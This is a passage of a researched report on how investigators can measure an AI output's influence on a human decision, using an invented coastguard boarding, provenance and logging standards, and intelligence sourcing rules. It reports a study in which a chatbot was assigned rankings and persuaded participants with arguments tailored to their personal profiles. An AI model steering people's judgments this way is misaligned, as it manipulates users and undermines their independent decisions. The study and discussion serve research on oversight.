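An investigator will usually ask the decision-maker how much the AI's output mattered. Several experiments compare such answers with behaviour. Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants whether they had felt pressure from the AIs or found them pushy. Every group's average answer was between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, yet the groups switched in 33% to 64% of their disagreements with the AIs. People who felt more pressure reliably switched more often in only one of the nine groups. Pressure may have been the wrong thing to ask about, since people can find an explanation convincing without feeling pushed. When asked whether the AI had guided their opinion, participants gave average answers between 2.8 and 3.6.

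Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked about influence directly. They had 240 Americans with investing experience rank three pharmaceutical companies, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. The researchers chose real companies that could defensibly be ranked in any order, and removed their names. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.4, argued for one of the six possible rankings. The researchers rotated through all six, regardless of the participant's initial ranking.

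This rotation helps separate the chatbot's influence from participants' own second thoughts. The distance between two rankings is the total number of places the companies move. With three companies, it can be 0, 2 or 4, and any ranking is on average 2.67 from one picked at random. If participants had reconsidered without being swayed by the chatbot, their average distance from its ranking would have stayed about the same. Instead, it fell from 2.65 to about 1.4, and 47% of participants changed their ranking.

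For half of the participants, the chatbot tailored its arguments to their work, age, income and values, while using the same evidence as for the others and defending its assigned ranking. In this group, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others. This group also reported being influenced more by the chatbot, with an average of 5.20 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 4.46, but the two groups' ratings of its correctness, intelligence and trustworthiness were not detectably different.

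Even the direct question was an imperfect guide to influence. Participants who started further from the chatbot's ranking moved further towards it (a correlation of 0.40), partly because they had more room to move. Yet they did not reliably report more influence, and they rated the chatbot's ranking as less correct. An officer who truthfully says that the classifier's output was unconvincing may therefore still have been influenced by it.

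The participants answered within minutes, with the conversation still on screen, whereas an officer might answer months later, knowing how the boarding turned out. Accident investigators have sometimes found that recorded data contradict what a crew remembers.

Trust is an even less direct measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and argues that trust ratings don't reveal whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats reliance as behavior rather than a feeling. People may follow a system without trusting it, because it saves time or reduces their workload.

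### Evidence from professionals

Participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed were novices, so the results are limited evidence about coastguard officers, intelligence analysts or doctors. Rahman and colleagues cite two studies in which medical professionals' opinions of advice were a poor guide to how they used it. In one, radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on the advice. In the other, clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they had strongly disagreed with them at first.

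Expertise may still reduce influence. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the more experienced investors reported being influenced less than the others (4.29 against 5.14) and moved less towards the chatbot's ranking (0.96 against 1.40). The difference in movement was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The investors also rated their own expertise, so the result is weak evidence about people with formal training and years of practice.

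### The responsibility quantification model

Douer and Meyer's responsibility model needs no first judgment. Its measure of the human share, given earlier, is

H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

or the fraction of the uncertainty about the action *Z* that remains once the machine's output *Y* is known. For an action that people take with probability *p*, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

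It equals 1 when *p* is 50% and 0 when the action is certain.

In the invented coastguard trial from the section on formal tests, officers board 60% of ships when they see the flag and 30% when they don't. They see it in half the cases, so they board 45% of ships overall, which gives an entropy of 0.993. The entropy is 0.971 with the flag and 0.881 without it, for an average of 0.926. The human share is therefore 0.926/0.993, or 93%.

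That leaves 7% for the classifier, although the flag doubled the boarding rate from 30% to 60% and made the difference in at least half of the boardings that followed it. Both results are correct. The 93% reflects how hard it is to predict an officer's action from the display alone, which is still very hard at those boarding rates. But saying that humans contributed 93% would badly mislead a reader who wanted to know how many boardings the classifier had caused.

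The formula can also attribute influence to a machine that had none. If the officers and the classifier are always right, the classifier's output predicts every action perfectly and the human share is 0, even if the officers never look at the display. This happens because the ratio measures association, which amounts to influence only if nothing else makes the person and the machine agree. An accurate officer and an accurate classifier will often agree about the same ship because both are right.

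Douer and Meyer use the model mainly to predict how much a person can contribute to a system, assuming the person combines all the information perfectly. Their example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who has some independent information. The human share depends mostly on the ratio of the machine's *detection sensitivity* to the operator's. Detection sensitivity is the number of standard deviations between the average readings for targets and non-targets. If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the human share falls below 20%, and beyond three times it is close to zero.

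The human share rises again if the operator and the designers disagree about how serious mistakes are. An operator who considers a wrongful attack far worse than the designers did relies less on the machine, even if it is three times as sensitive, and the human share can then reach 40% to 50%.

The model gives the same share whether the operator must approve each attack or can only veto it. But it leaves out time, and having five seconds to veto an attack is very different from being able to delay approval.

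### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students. The students played factory inspectors who had to decide from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green square showed them a computer's classification. For half of the students, the lengths of good and defective items overlapped so much that the best possible unaided judgment would be right only 69% of the time. For the other half, the lengths overlapped less, and the best unaided judgment would be right 87% of the time. Each student classified 100 items with a computer that was 69% accurate and 100 with one that was 87% accurate.

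| Student's best accuracy alone | System's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted three of the four results fairly well. The exception was the students with the harder task and the better system, who should have deferred to the system almost completely but often overruled it. They would have done better to follow the coloured square every time. An investigator who knew only that the system was much more accurate than these students, and inferred that they had followed it, would often have been wrong.

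Coincidental agreement also affects the measured shares. Under the model's assumptions, a student in the last row who never looked at the square would have had a human share of about 77% rather than 100%, because two judges who are each right 87% of the time mostly give the same answers. The right comparisons for the measured 60% are therefore 77% for no influence and 47% for ideal use of the system.

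The students also rated how much they had relied on each system and how much it had contributed. Their sense of responsibility correlated strongly with the model's predictions. They were in a good position to judge because they had just worked with two systems and learned after every item whether they had been right, whereas an officer with one ship has no similar basis for comparison.

Douer and Meyer's later measure for single events, which gave the operator 79% in the alarm example, also assumes that people combine their own information with the system's perfectly. That assumption failed when the students had a system much better than themselves, so for a person who behaved as they did, a retrospective calculation would probably overstate the machine's influence. The calculation also requires the operator's own observation as a probability, which an investigator would usually have to estimate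 afterwards.

### From averages to one boarding

Advice with the same average weight can affect decisions very differently. Suppose a group of officers all start at 50%, see an estimate of 95% and give it an average weight of 0.4. If every officer moves 40% of the way, they all end at 68%, which is not enough for any of them to board. If 40% of them adopt the estimate and the rest ignore it, 40% board. Many of Liu and Sinchaisri's participants divided in this way over whether to open the advice at all.

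The weight an officer must give the estimate for it to change the decision depends on where the officer starts. An officer at 71% who sees an estimate of 95% needs a weight of only about 0.17 to reach the threshold of 75%. The average weights in Liu and Sinchaisri's game were all well above that, so if this officer read the estimate, it probably changed the decision. If the officer had started at 60%, the necessary weight would have been 0.43, which is close to those averages, and the experiments would give little indication of whether the estimate changed the decision.

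Both calculations need the person's judgment from before they saw the advice, and decisions in the field rarely include one. The officer usually sees the classifier's flag together with everything else and records only the order. If an interviewer later asks what the officer would have thought without the flag, the officer has to imagine not having seen it. With a language model's summary, there may be no number to compare. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that such outputs can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, so it can be unclear what following them would mean.

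A coastguard service could collect first judgments by asking officers for a probability before the flag appears, at least on a sample of patrols. Officers might not have time for this, and it might change their behaviour, because people who have just given a number may be more reluctant to change it. Only four of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review presented the advice alongside the problem, as happens on most patrols, so there is much less evidence about how people use advice when they aren't asked for their own view first.

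## What provenance standards and system logs record

To choose the right removal test for the boarding, an investigator needs facts recorded at the time, such as whether the summary drew on the classifier's flag and whether the officer opened the display. Several standards cover such records, but they were mostly designed for other uses, such as proving that a photograph is genuine or that a company may train a model on a dataset. Each therefore supplies only some of what the investigator needs.

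### The PROV model

The most general standard is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) issued in 2013. Dublin Core's *PROV* lists it as a family of twelve documents. The central one, W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), describes the history of a piece of data using three types of thing:

- An *entity* is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as the drone photograph, the flag or the boarding order.
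- An *activity* takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Classifying the photograph is an activity, and so is the officer's decision.
- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or running software.

Four relations matter most for tracing influence:

| Relation | Meaning | Boarding example |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | An activity begins to use an entity | The officer's decision uses the flag |
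| Generation | An activity finishes producing a new entity | Classifying the photograph produces the flag |
| Derivation | An entity results from transforming, updating or building on another | The summary restates the flag |
| Influence | One thing has the capacity to affect another | All of the above |

PROV also has a written notation. In that notation, the boarding example with four inputs looks like this:

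```
used(classify, photograph)
wasGeneratedBy(flag, classify)
used(summarise, flag)
wasGeneratedBy(summary, summarise)
wasDerivedFrom(summary, flag)
used(decide, flag)
used(decide, summary)
used(decide, radar_track)
used(decide, analyst_report)
wasGeneratedBy(order, decide)
wasAssociatedWith(decide, officer)
```

The fifth line shows that the summary was derived from the flag. An investigator who has that line knows that removing the flag also removes the summary's finding, which leaves odds of 2.5 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. W3C describes a similar problem, in which decision-makers receive the same piece of knowledge from several sources and need to check where each source got it.

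PROV can also represent an input that depended on the flag without repeating it. If the flag prompted the analyst to investigate the ship using separate sources, PROV can record the flag as the "trigger" that started the analyst's activity, without recording the report as derived from the flag.

The graph's last six lines, which concern the officer, would be the same whether the flag changed the officer's decision or the officer ignored it. The graph shows which variables could depend on which, but a structural causal model also needs the equation that determines the decision from its inputs.

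Someone could add a line saying that the order was derived from the flag, but that would be their conclusion about influence, and an investigator would have to ask how they reached it. W3C warns that a product isn't necessarily derived from everything used in producing it. If a painter mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas, the painting isn't derived from that paint. Derivation requires some influence during the activity, and PROV leaves it to whoever writes the record to decide whether there was any.

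PROV's "influence" relation doesn't show how much an output shaped a decision, because it counts every usage as an influence. Under that definition, the flag influenced the decision as soon as the officer began to use it, even if the officer then dismissed it as a false alarm.

The times in a PROV record can be better evidence. By definition, an entity can't have affected an activity that had not yet begun to use it. If the officer gave the order at 02:10 and first opened the flag at 02:15, the flag didn't influence the order directly, though it could have influenced it through the summary. But times are optional in PROV, and a system might log usage when it displays the flag, not when the officer reads it.

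### Signed photographs

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a photograph, video or other file. C2PA calls this history a *manifest*, or a "Content Credential" for general audiences. The manifest contains assertions about the file, such as when a camera took the picture or how someone edited it. Version 2.4 of C2PA's explainer describes a *content binding*, which ties the manifest to one file.

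The binding usually includes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. If any part of the file changes, so does the hash. To check the drone photograph, software recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest and verifies the signature. It also checks the signer against what C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls a "trust model", which sets out whose signatures to accept.

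If everything matches, the investigator knows who vouched for the assertions and that nobody has altered the photograph or the manifest since. The assertions could still be wrong, because a camera whose clock is an hour fast will sign the wrong time with a valid signature. The check also covers only the file. It can show that the drone took this photograph, but not how the classifier labeled it or whether the officer gave that label any weight.

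Many programs discard metadata when they compress or re-save an image, and the manifest can be lost with it. There is then nothing to verify, but a missing manifest isn't evidence of tampering, since most photographs don't have one. C2PA's remedy is a "soft" binding, which the website imgkey describes as a watermark or fingerprint that survives moderate changes to the image. Software can use it to look up a copy of the manifest if someone stored one elsewhere.

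A soft match is enough to show where a picture came from, but it's a weaker basis for replay because the classifier might have given a different output for a slightly cropped or compressed copy. An engineer who reruns the classifier needs the exact file it received. The manifests may not document every such copy, because C2PA recommends creating them as rarely as possible, at significant events such as the original capture or an export from an editing program. Signing each manifest takes work and may require an online connection.

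Some devices have signing built in, including Leica's M11-P camera (2023) and Google's Pixel 10 phone (2025). A coastguard would need drones with the same feature, and every program between the drone and the officer would have to preserve the manifest.

### Histories of datasets

The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, developed standards for describing datasets. jotup.co's *Leading Corporations Introduce Data Provenance Standards* lists eight proposed standards, which cover the data's source, legal rights, privacy and protection, generation date, type, generation method, intended use and restrictions, and lineage.

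OASIS (2025), a standards organisation, announced that it would develop version 1.0.0 into a formal technical standard, with backing from companies including Cisco, IBM, Intel and Microsoft. In May 2026, OASIS opened a draft called Data Provenance Metadata 1.0 for public comment (*Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026). The committee responsible for the draft had eight voting members.

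The evidence of adoption is limited and comes from the standards' supporters. OASIS reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has integrated the alliance's framework into its model cards, the pages that describe each model. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) is a case study of using the standards when clearing datasets for AI training and testing.

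These standards add information about a model's history that PROV can represent but doesn't require, and that C2PA doesn't cover. Suppose the officer had flags from two classifiers made by different companies. If the lineage records showed that both were trained on the same photographs, an investigator would have reason to suspect that their errors were correlated, though an engineer would still have to measure the correlation.

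### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation in use.

The article doesn't list the events for most systems. It sets a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must include:

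- the start and end time of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

Even this list doesn't include what the verifiers thought before they saw the match, or how long they looked at it. It also leaves out the inputs for searches that found nothing, which an investigator would need to check whether the system had missed someone.

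Article 19 requires a system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws can change the period. A coastguard that used a classifier on a vendor's servers might control very few of the logs. Having the logs may not be enough either, since IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-market companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

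None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them less than two weeks beforehand. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include law enforcement, according to National Law Review, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

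Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A high-risk classifier that a coastguard bought in 2026 and left unchanged could therefore be exempt from the Act's logging requirements until then.

The regulation also allows the Commission's AI Office to order companies under its direct supervision to retain data and documents. These are mainly companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models, so they might include the maker of the language model that wrote the officer's summary. The office has five years to act on an infringement, ten times the minimum retention period for logs, so without such an order the logs could be deleted long before it opened a case.

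The duties might not apply to a ship classifier at all. Most of the law-enforcement and border-control uses in Annex III concern people, not vessels. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as purely military targeting systems. A coastguard's position is less clear, because it might use the same drone to look for smugglers one night and foreign warships the next. Verfassungsblog points out that national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice. Under Recital 24, a military system that is later used for law enforcement does fall within the Act's scope.

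### Draft standards for AI logs

Because Article 12 specifies so little about what to log, much will depend on technical standards. The main international one is ISO/IEC 24970. ISS's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* gives its scope as "common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model" for logging events in AI systems. That wording suggests a record of what the system does, but leaves open whether the record includes what the user sees.

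National standards bodies finished voting on a draft of ISO/IEC 24970 in February 2026. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had reached the final draft stage and that a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. An earlier listing, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, gave June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970.

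AI agents need more detailed logs because a single task can involve dozens of model calls and tool results. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has drafted common names for the data in such logs, including the model, its temperature (which controls how random its choices are), the random seed and each tool call. Under these conventions, which were still under development in 2025, developers should not record the text of prompts and replies by default, because it can be bulky and sensitive. An engineer would need that text to replay the summary without the flag, so an agent's log could follow the conventions and still have the same gap as Who&When's logs.

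### Records that an influence test needs

To test an AI output's influence later, an investigator needs five kinds of record. The exact inputs, along with the model versions and settings, make replay possible. Display logs show whether the officer opened a given input. The officer's judgment before seeing the AI output is the starting point for calculating the weight of advice. The alternatives the officer rejected show what would probably have happened instead of the boarding, and may reveal how much evidence the officer required.

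| Record needed | PROV | C2PA | OASIS draft | AI Act logs | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inputs | Identifies them, doesn't store them | Verifies that a file is unchanged | Describes whole datasets | Only for biometric matches | Optional |
| Model version and settings | Optional details | Can name the software that made or edited a file | No | Must help identify major changes | Yes |
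| What the person saw and opened, and when | Can record use, with optional times | No | No | Only session times and verifiers' names, for biometric systems | No |
| Judgment before the AI output | Possible, not required | No | No | Not required | No |
| Alternatives rejected | Possible, not required | No | No | Not required | No |

PROV comes closest because it can describe almost anything. It can represent a first judgment as an entity with its own time of generation. It also has a type called a *plan*, meaning the steps an agent intended to follow, which could represent the service's rule for boarding. But a record can comply with PROV without including either, so the main gap is in what organisations choose or have to record about people.

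Suppose the coastguard did record all five, and its log for the night included these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | After seeing the radar track and the analyst's report, the officer enters a probability of 71% |
| 02:14 | The officer opens the flag |
| 02:15 | The officer enters 95% |
| 02:17 | The officer opens the summary |
| 02:20 | The officer orders the boarding and notes a rejected alternative, following the ship until daylight |

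The officer was below the 75% threshold before opening the flag and well above it a minute later, and had not yet opened the summary. This is about the strongest evidence of influence on a single decision that one can get, but it isn't proof. The officer might have become more suspicious after another ten minutes with the same radar track, or might have boarded at 71% if the ship had started to speed away.

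The result also depends on the order in which the officer opened the items. If the officer had opened the summary first, the probability would have risen from 71% to 91%, and the flag would have appeared to make no difference to the decision. The investigator would also need the PROV record to see that the summary had only repeated the flag.

For software that ranks ships, the service would have to save the whole list, because the rejected alternatives include ships whose entries the officer never opened.

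### Storage, secrecy and privacy

Video takes up far more space than text logs. At 5 megabits per second, an hour of drone footage comes to 2.25 gigabytes, so eight hours a day for six months comes to about 3.3 terabytes. That is cheap to store on shore but hard to send from a ship over a slow satellite link. A service could instead send only a hash of each video and leave the footage on the drone. The hash would later prove that a surviving copy was genuine, but rerunning the classifier would require the footage itself.

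Keeping the model can be harder than keeping its inputs. If a vendor hosts the language model and withdraws the version that was used, an engineer can only give the saved documents to a different model. That would show what the new model does without the flag, which may differ from what the old one would have done.

Provenance standards allow some secrecy. A PROV record can refer to a restricted document by an identifier alone, so an investigator could see that the summary and the analyst's report shared a source without learning what it was. C2PA lets someone remove an assertion, such as the drone's location, if the new manifest records the removal. The AI Act doesn't require law-enforcement bodies to include sensitive operational data when they report incidents. Intelligence agencies have their own rules for citing secret sources.

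Photographs of a ship's crew are personal data, and so is a log of every screen an officer opens. Article 26 lets data protection law override the six-month minimum, and it requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system in their workplace. Most records could be deleted on schedule, keeping only those from boardings that go wrong and a random sample from uneventful patrols. The sample would give investigators something to compare the problem boardings with, and this would take far less data than keeping everything.

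### Records written for protection

People who expect someone to examine their records may write them with that in mind. An officer could open every display to appear thorough, or look at the flag before entering a judgment that was supposed to come first. An officer who had relied on the classifier might cite the radar track as the reason for boarding, because that reason would be easier to defend.

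Organisations have similar incentives. IAPP describes companies that present an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. It recommends asking instead for a named reviewer with authority to decide, the conditions that trigger an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A company could still produce all three after the fact.

Signatures and timestamps make it harder to rewrite an entry later, but they don't ensure that its author told the truth, so it helps to know who the author was. PROV lets people group statements into a *bundle* and record who created it and when. If the classifier's vendor and the coastguard each supplied a bundle about the same night, an investigator could compare them, and might give more weight to an entry that went against its author's interests.

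Automatic records leave less room for misreporting than typed explanations do, and investigators can check one against the other. If an officer reports reading an AI summary carefully, but the display log shows it was open for two seconds, investigators have good reason to doubt the report. A log showing the summary open for ten minutes is weaker evidence that the officer read it, because the officer may have been away from the screen.

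## How intelligence agencies cite and weigh sources

A log can show that an analyst opened a document, but not whether it influenced the analyst's conclusions. US intelligence analysts have to supply some of that missing information, because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, requires them to cite the sources on which particular judgments depend. The rule is in Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which dates from January 2015 and replaced a 2007 version. In the boarding example, such a rule could apply to the analyst's report but not to the officer's order.

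### What Directive 206 requires

An analyst must add a *source reference citation*, a numbered endnote, when the text names a source directly (with "according to", for example) or when a specific judgment, estimate, alternative hypothesis or level of confidence depends on a source. The endnote gives the source's originator, date and classification, and an identifier that lets a reader with the right access find it.

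Analysts can use an *appended reference citation* for material that relates to the analysis but doesn't "expressly affect or support" any specific part of it. These citations are optional, and each needs a short explanation of why it is there. Analysts may not add them merely to show how much they read. An endnote is therefore the analyst's statement that a source mattered. But an uncited source may still have influenced the analysis, because the directive doesn't require analysts to mention a source they read and wrongly thought unimportant.

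The directive doesn't define "depends". Suppose two informants independently report a drug shipment, and either report alone would have convinced the analyst. Under the but-for test, the judgment depends on neither. Analysts would surely cite both, so in practice "depends" seems closer to Halpern's "part of a cause".

Analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. If a newspaper repeats a police report, they should normally cite the police report itself. This makes it easier to notice when two apparent sources have the same origin, but it can also hide an AI tool's influence. An analyst might learn about the ship from a language model's summary, follow its reference to an informant's report, and cite only the report. The citation would be correct, but an investigator wouldn't know from it that the summary had led the analyst to the report.

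A source whose quality bears on a specific judgment also needs a *source descriptor*, a brief account of matters such as the source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information and the chance of deception. For intelligence and diplomatic reports, analysts must derive the descriptor from the report itself and explain any substantial change.

A *source summary statement* covers all the sources together. It should describe their strengths and weaknesses, identify those most important to the key judgments, and explain which ones corroborate or conflict with one another. It is the directive's closest equivalent to a statement of relative influence, but it is only "strongly encouraged".

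For the boarding, the analyst might write that the judgment rests mainly on one informant at the port, and that the classifier's flag prompted the inquiry but is not part of the evidence. An investigator would then know that the officer would have had no analyst's report without the flag. But the analyst could leave out the flag and still comply with the directive, because the flag only prompted the inquiry and doesn't support any judgment in the report.

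### Records and urgent reports

The agency must keep a record of sources that can change or disappear, such as web pages, chat sessions and phone calls, for at least a year. If a product has a stated period of validity, the agency must keep its source information for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. It must also keep the finished product, with all its sourcing, as a document of record.

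In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, an agency may issue a product before the sourcing is complete. It must reissue the product with full sourcing as soon as feasible and within 30 days. By then the analyst would probably know how the boarding had turned out. Someone who fills in the sources after a bad outcome may be tempted to give a doubtful source less prominence, so an investigator should ask for both versions.

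### The analytic standards

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203, 2015) sets nine standards for how analysts reason and write. One requires them to separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments. They should state any assumption an argument depends on and explain what would follow if it proved wrong. They should also explain which sources matter most, but the directive doesn't require a similar counterfactual about what they would have concluded without those sources.

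Under another standard, analysts should state how a major judgment differs from those published earlier and what new information or reasoning led to the change. Successive reports on the same subject can therefore provide a rough before-and-after comparison, like the officer's two probability entries in the imagined log. The comparison is weaker when months separate the reports, because other things will have changed too.

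Analysts who express a probability in words must use a fixed scale, on which "likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Suppose an analyst had combined the radar track and the informant's report, without the classifier, and told the officer only that smuggling was "likely". That evidence puts the probability at 71%, below the 75% at which the officer boards, but both figures fall within the range for "likely". An investigator who has only the word can't apply the but-for test, because an officer who took it to mean 78% would have boarded and one who took it to mean 70% would not.

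### Grading the source and the information

Many armed forces and police services also grade each report with a letter for the source and a number for the information. This is often called the Admiralty system, and NATO uses a version of it.

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
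| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

The grader chooses the letter and the number separately, so a usually reliable informant who tells an improbable story gets B5. An informant with no record would start at F. Neither Directive 203 nor 206 requires such a grade, since both rely on descriptions in words.

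People who use the scales don't keep them as separate as the design requires. In a study for the US Army, Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) found that graders tended to pair the letters with the numbers, A with 1 and B with 2. In another Army study, Samet (1975) asked officers how likely graded reports were to be true. Their answers depended more on the number than on the letter.

A grade concerns whether a report is true, while a likelihood ratio measures how well the report distinguishes a smuggler from an innocent ship. A radar track that correctly places a ship 40 miles offshore could deserve A1 and still have a ratio of 1, if both kinds of ship are equally likely to be there. An investigator therefore can't use the grades to work out how much each report should have influenced the officer.

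A grade of 1 requires confirmation from an independent source. If someone grades the classifier's flag "confirmed" because a language model's summary restates it, the error will be hard to find later, because the digit doesn't identify the confirming source.

### Curveball and the 2002 estimate

The best-known failure to describe such a dependence predates both directives. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. It stated that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological weapons. Most of the information behind that claim came from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany.

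German intelligence officers interviewed Curveball and passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans did not let American officers question him. His claims were false. The CIA finally interviewed him in 2004 and withdrew his reporting, and in 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had made the story up.

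President George W. Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb to find out what had gone wrong. In its 2005 report, the commission concluded that the judgment about mobile facilities had rested almost exclusively on Curveball, though the estimate had attributed it to multiple sources. The other human sources had supplied only one report each, and the commission found that the estimate's wording made the evidence look much broader than it was.

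The other reports were poor corroboration. One came from a man whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had introduced to the Defense Intelligence Agency. In May 2002 the agency issued a notice that he was a fabricator, but it didn't recall his report, and analysts used it in the estimate five months later. Another source, an asylum seeker, recanted after the war.

Analysts were also impressed by how detailed and technically feasible Curveball's descriptions were. But a trained chemical engineer could describe a feasible plant even if he was lying, so feasibility was weak evidence that this one existed. The commission found that analysts had given his reports undue weight because they fitted what the analysts already believed. In Bayesian terms, the prior odds already included that belief, so a source's agreement with it shouldn't raise the likelihood ratio.

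After the invasion, physical evidence appeared to support Curveball's account. In May 2003, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency described two trailers found in Iraq as mobile biological weapons plants, partly because they resembled the ones in his account. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for the weapons, later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen. Because the agencies had relied partly on Curveball's account to interpret the trailers, their finding did not independently confirm it.

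Earlier assessments show roughly how much difference he made. In December 2000, after his first reports arrived, the agencies raised their assessment of Iraq's biological weapons programme and attributed the change to new intelligence. But the commission's finding is about the mobile facilities. Analysts had suspected since the 1990s that Iraq was hiding biological weapons work, and might well have stated that more general suspicion in 2002 without him.

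### Circular reporting

*Circular reporting* occurs when one statement reaches analysts by several routes and they mistake it for several sources. Curveball's statements went from the German service to the Defense Intelligence Agency, then into American assessments and the estimate. The British government's September 2002 dossier also described mobile laboratories, and much of the reporting behind that claim came from him too. A reader of both documents could easily have thought that two governments had reached the same conclusion independently. The officer makes the same mistake by counting the language model's summary as new evidence.

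Repetition can also remove the doubts attached to a statement. In its 2004 report on prewar intelligence, the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised "layering", in which analysts built new assessments on earlier judgments without carrying forward the uncertainty. An analyst who cites last year's assessment may be citing the same informant again without the original warning that nobody could question him.

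Not all of the false corroboration was circular, however. The exile group's source and the asylum seeker could have told stories like Curveball's without copying him, because people who wanted asylum or an invasion had reason to invent similar claims. Tracing every report to its origin would reveal repeated statements but not shared motives, so an analyst has to consider motives too.

Directive 206 would have helped with some of this. A reader who followed the citations to the most original sources would have found nearly 100 documents from one man, Curveball. A good summary statement would have disclosed that the judgment depended on a source whom American officers could not question. Counting citations could not have replaced that statement, since almost all the reports came from Curveball, but a count of human sources would have shown him as only one of several.

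The directive would have helped less with the doubts about Curveball's honesty. In autumn 2002, a German intelligence officer warned a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be a fabricator, and officials later disagreed about who had heard the warning. A descriptor must come from the source document, so if the people who circulate a report leave out such a warning, an analyst can follow the rule exactly and still pass on a misleading description.

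### Citing AI tools

ODNI extended the sourcing rules to AI in December 2024 with Intelligence Community Standard 206-01. The standard applies Directive 206 to public and commercial information and to intelligence derived from it, and covers both classification models and generative AI. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a 2017 version that was not public. ODNI (2025) has since posted the unclassified text in its public database.

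Pangea Research, which publishes guides for open-source analysts, explains that a citation of an AI tool must let a reader evaluate what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. The reasoning is similar to that for a human source, with a model's training data corresponding to an informant's access and its accuracy to the informant's record. Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a practitioner's checklist, lists the details to document: the tool's name, performance, training data origin, model version and relevant settings.

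The checklist's examples of performance figures are precision and recall. *Recall* is the share of smuggling ships that the classifier flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged ships that are smugglers. Precision depends on how common smugglers are. If the classifier flags 80% of smuggling ships and 10% of innocent ones, and half the ships in its test were smugglers, its precision would be

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 89%

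At the officer's prior odds of 1 to 10, the same classifier's precision is only 44%. An officer who saw "precision 89%" in an endnote could easily mistake it for the probability that this ship was smuggling. An analyst would also need the share of smuggling ships in the test to calculate the likelihood ratio from the precision and recall.

The standard includes an example descriptor for generative AI, which Mason reproduces in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, published on a software vendor's website. The descriptor names a fictional platform and quotes the prompt, which requests a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. A reader can learn a good deal from the prompt, including whether the analyst steered the model towards an answer. To replay the request, the reader would also need the version and settings on Zubic's checklist and any documents the platform had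 retrieved.

Chris Rasmussen, an ODNI adviser, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that analysts can also cite a model's inferences, judgments or scores, and how it arrived at them. This is useful for a classifier that gives a confidence score, but harder to do for a language model, whose account of its own reasoning may be incomplete.

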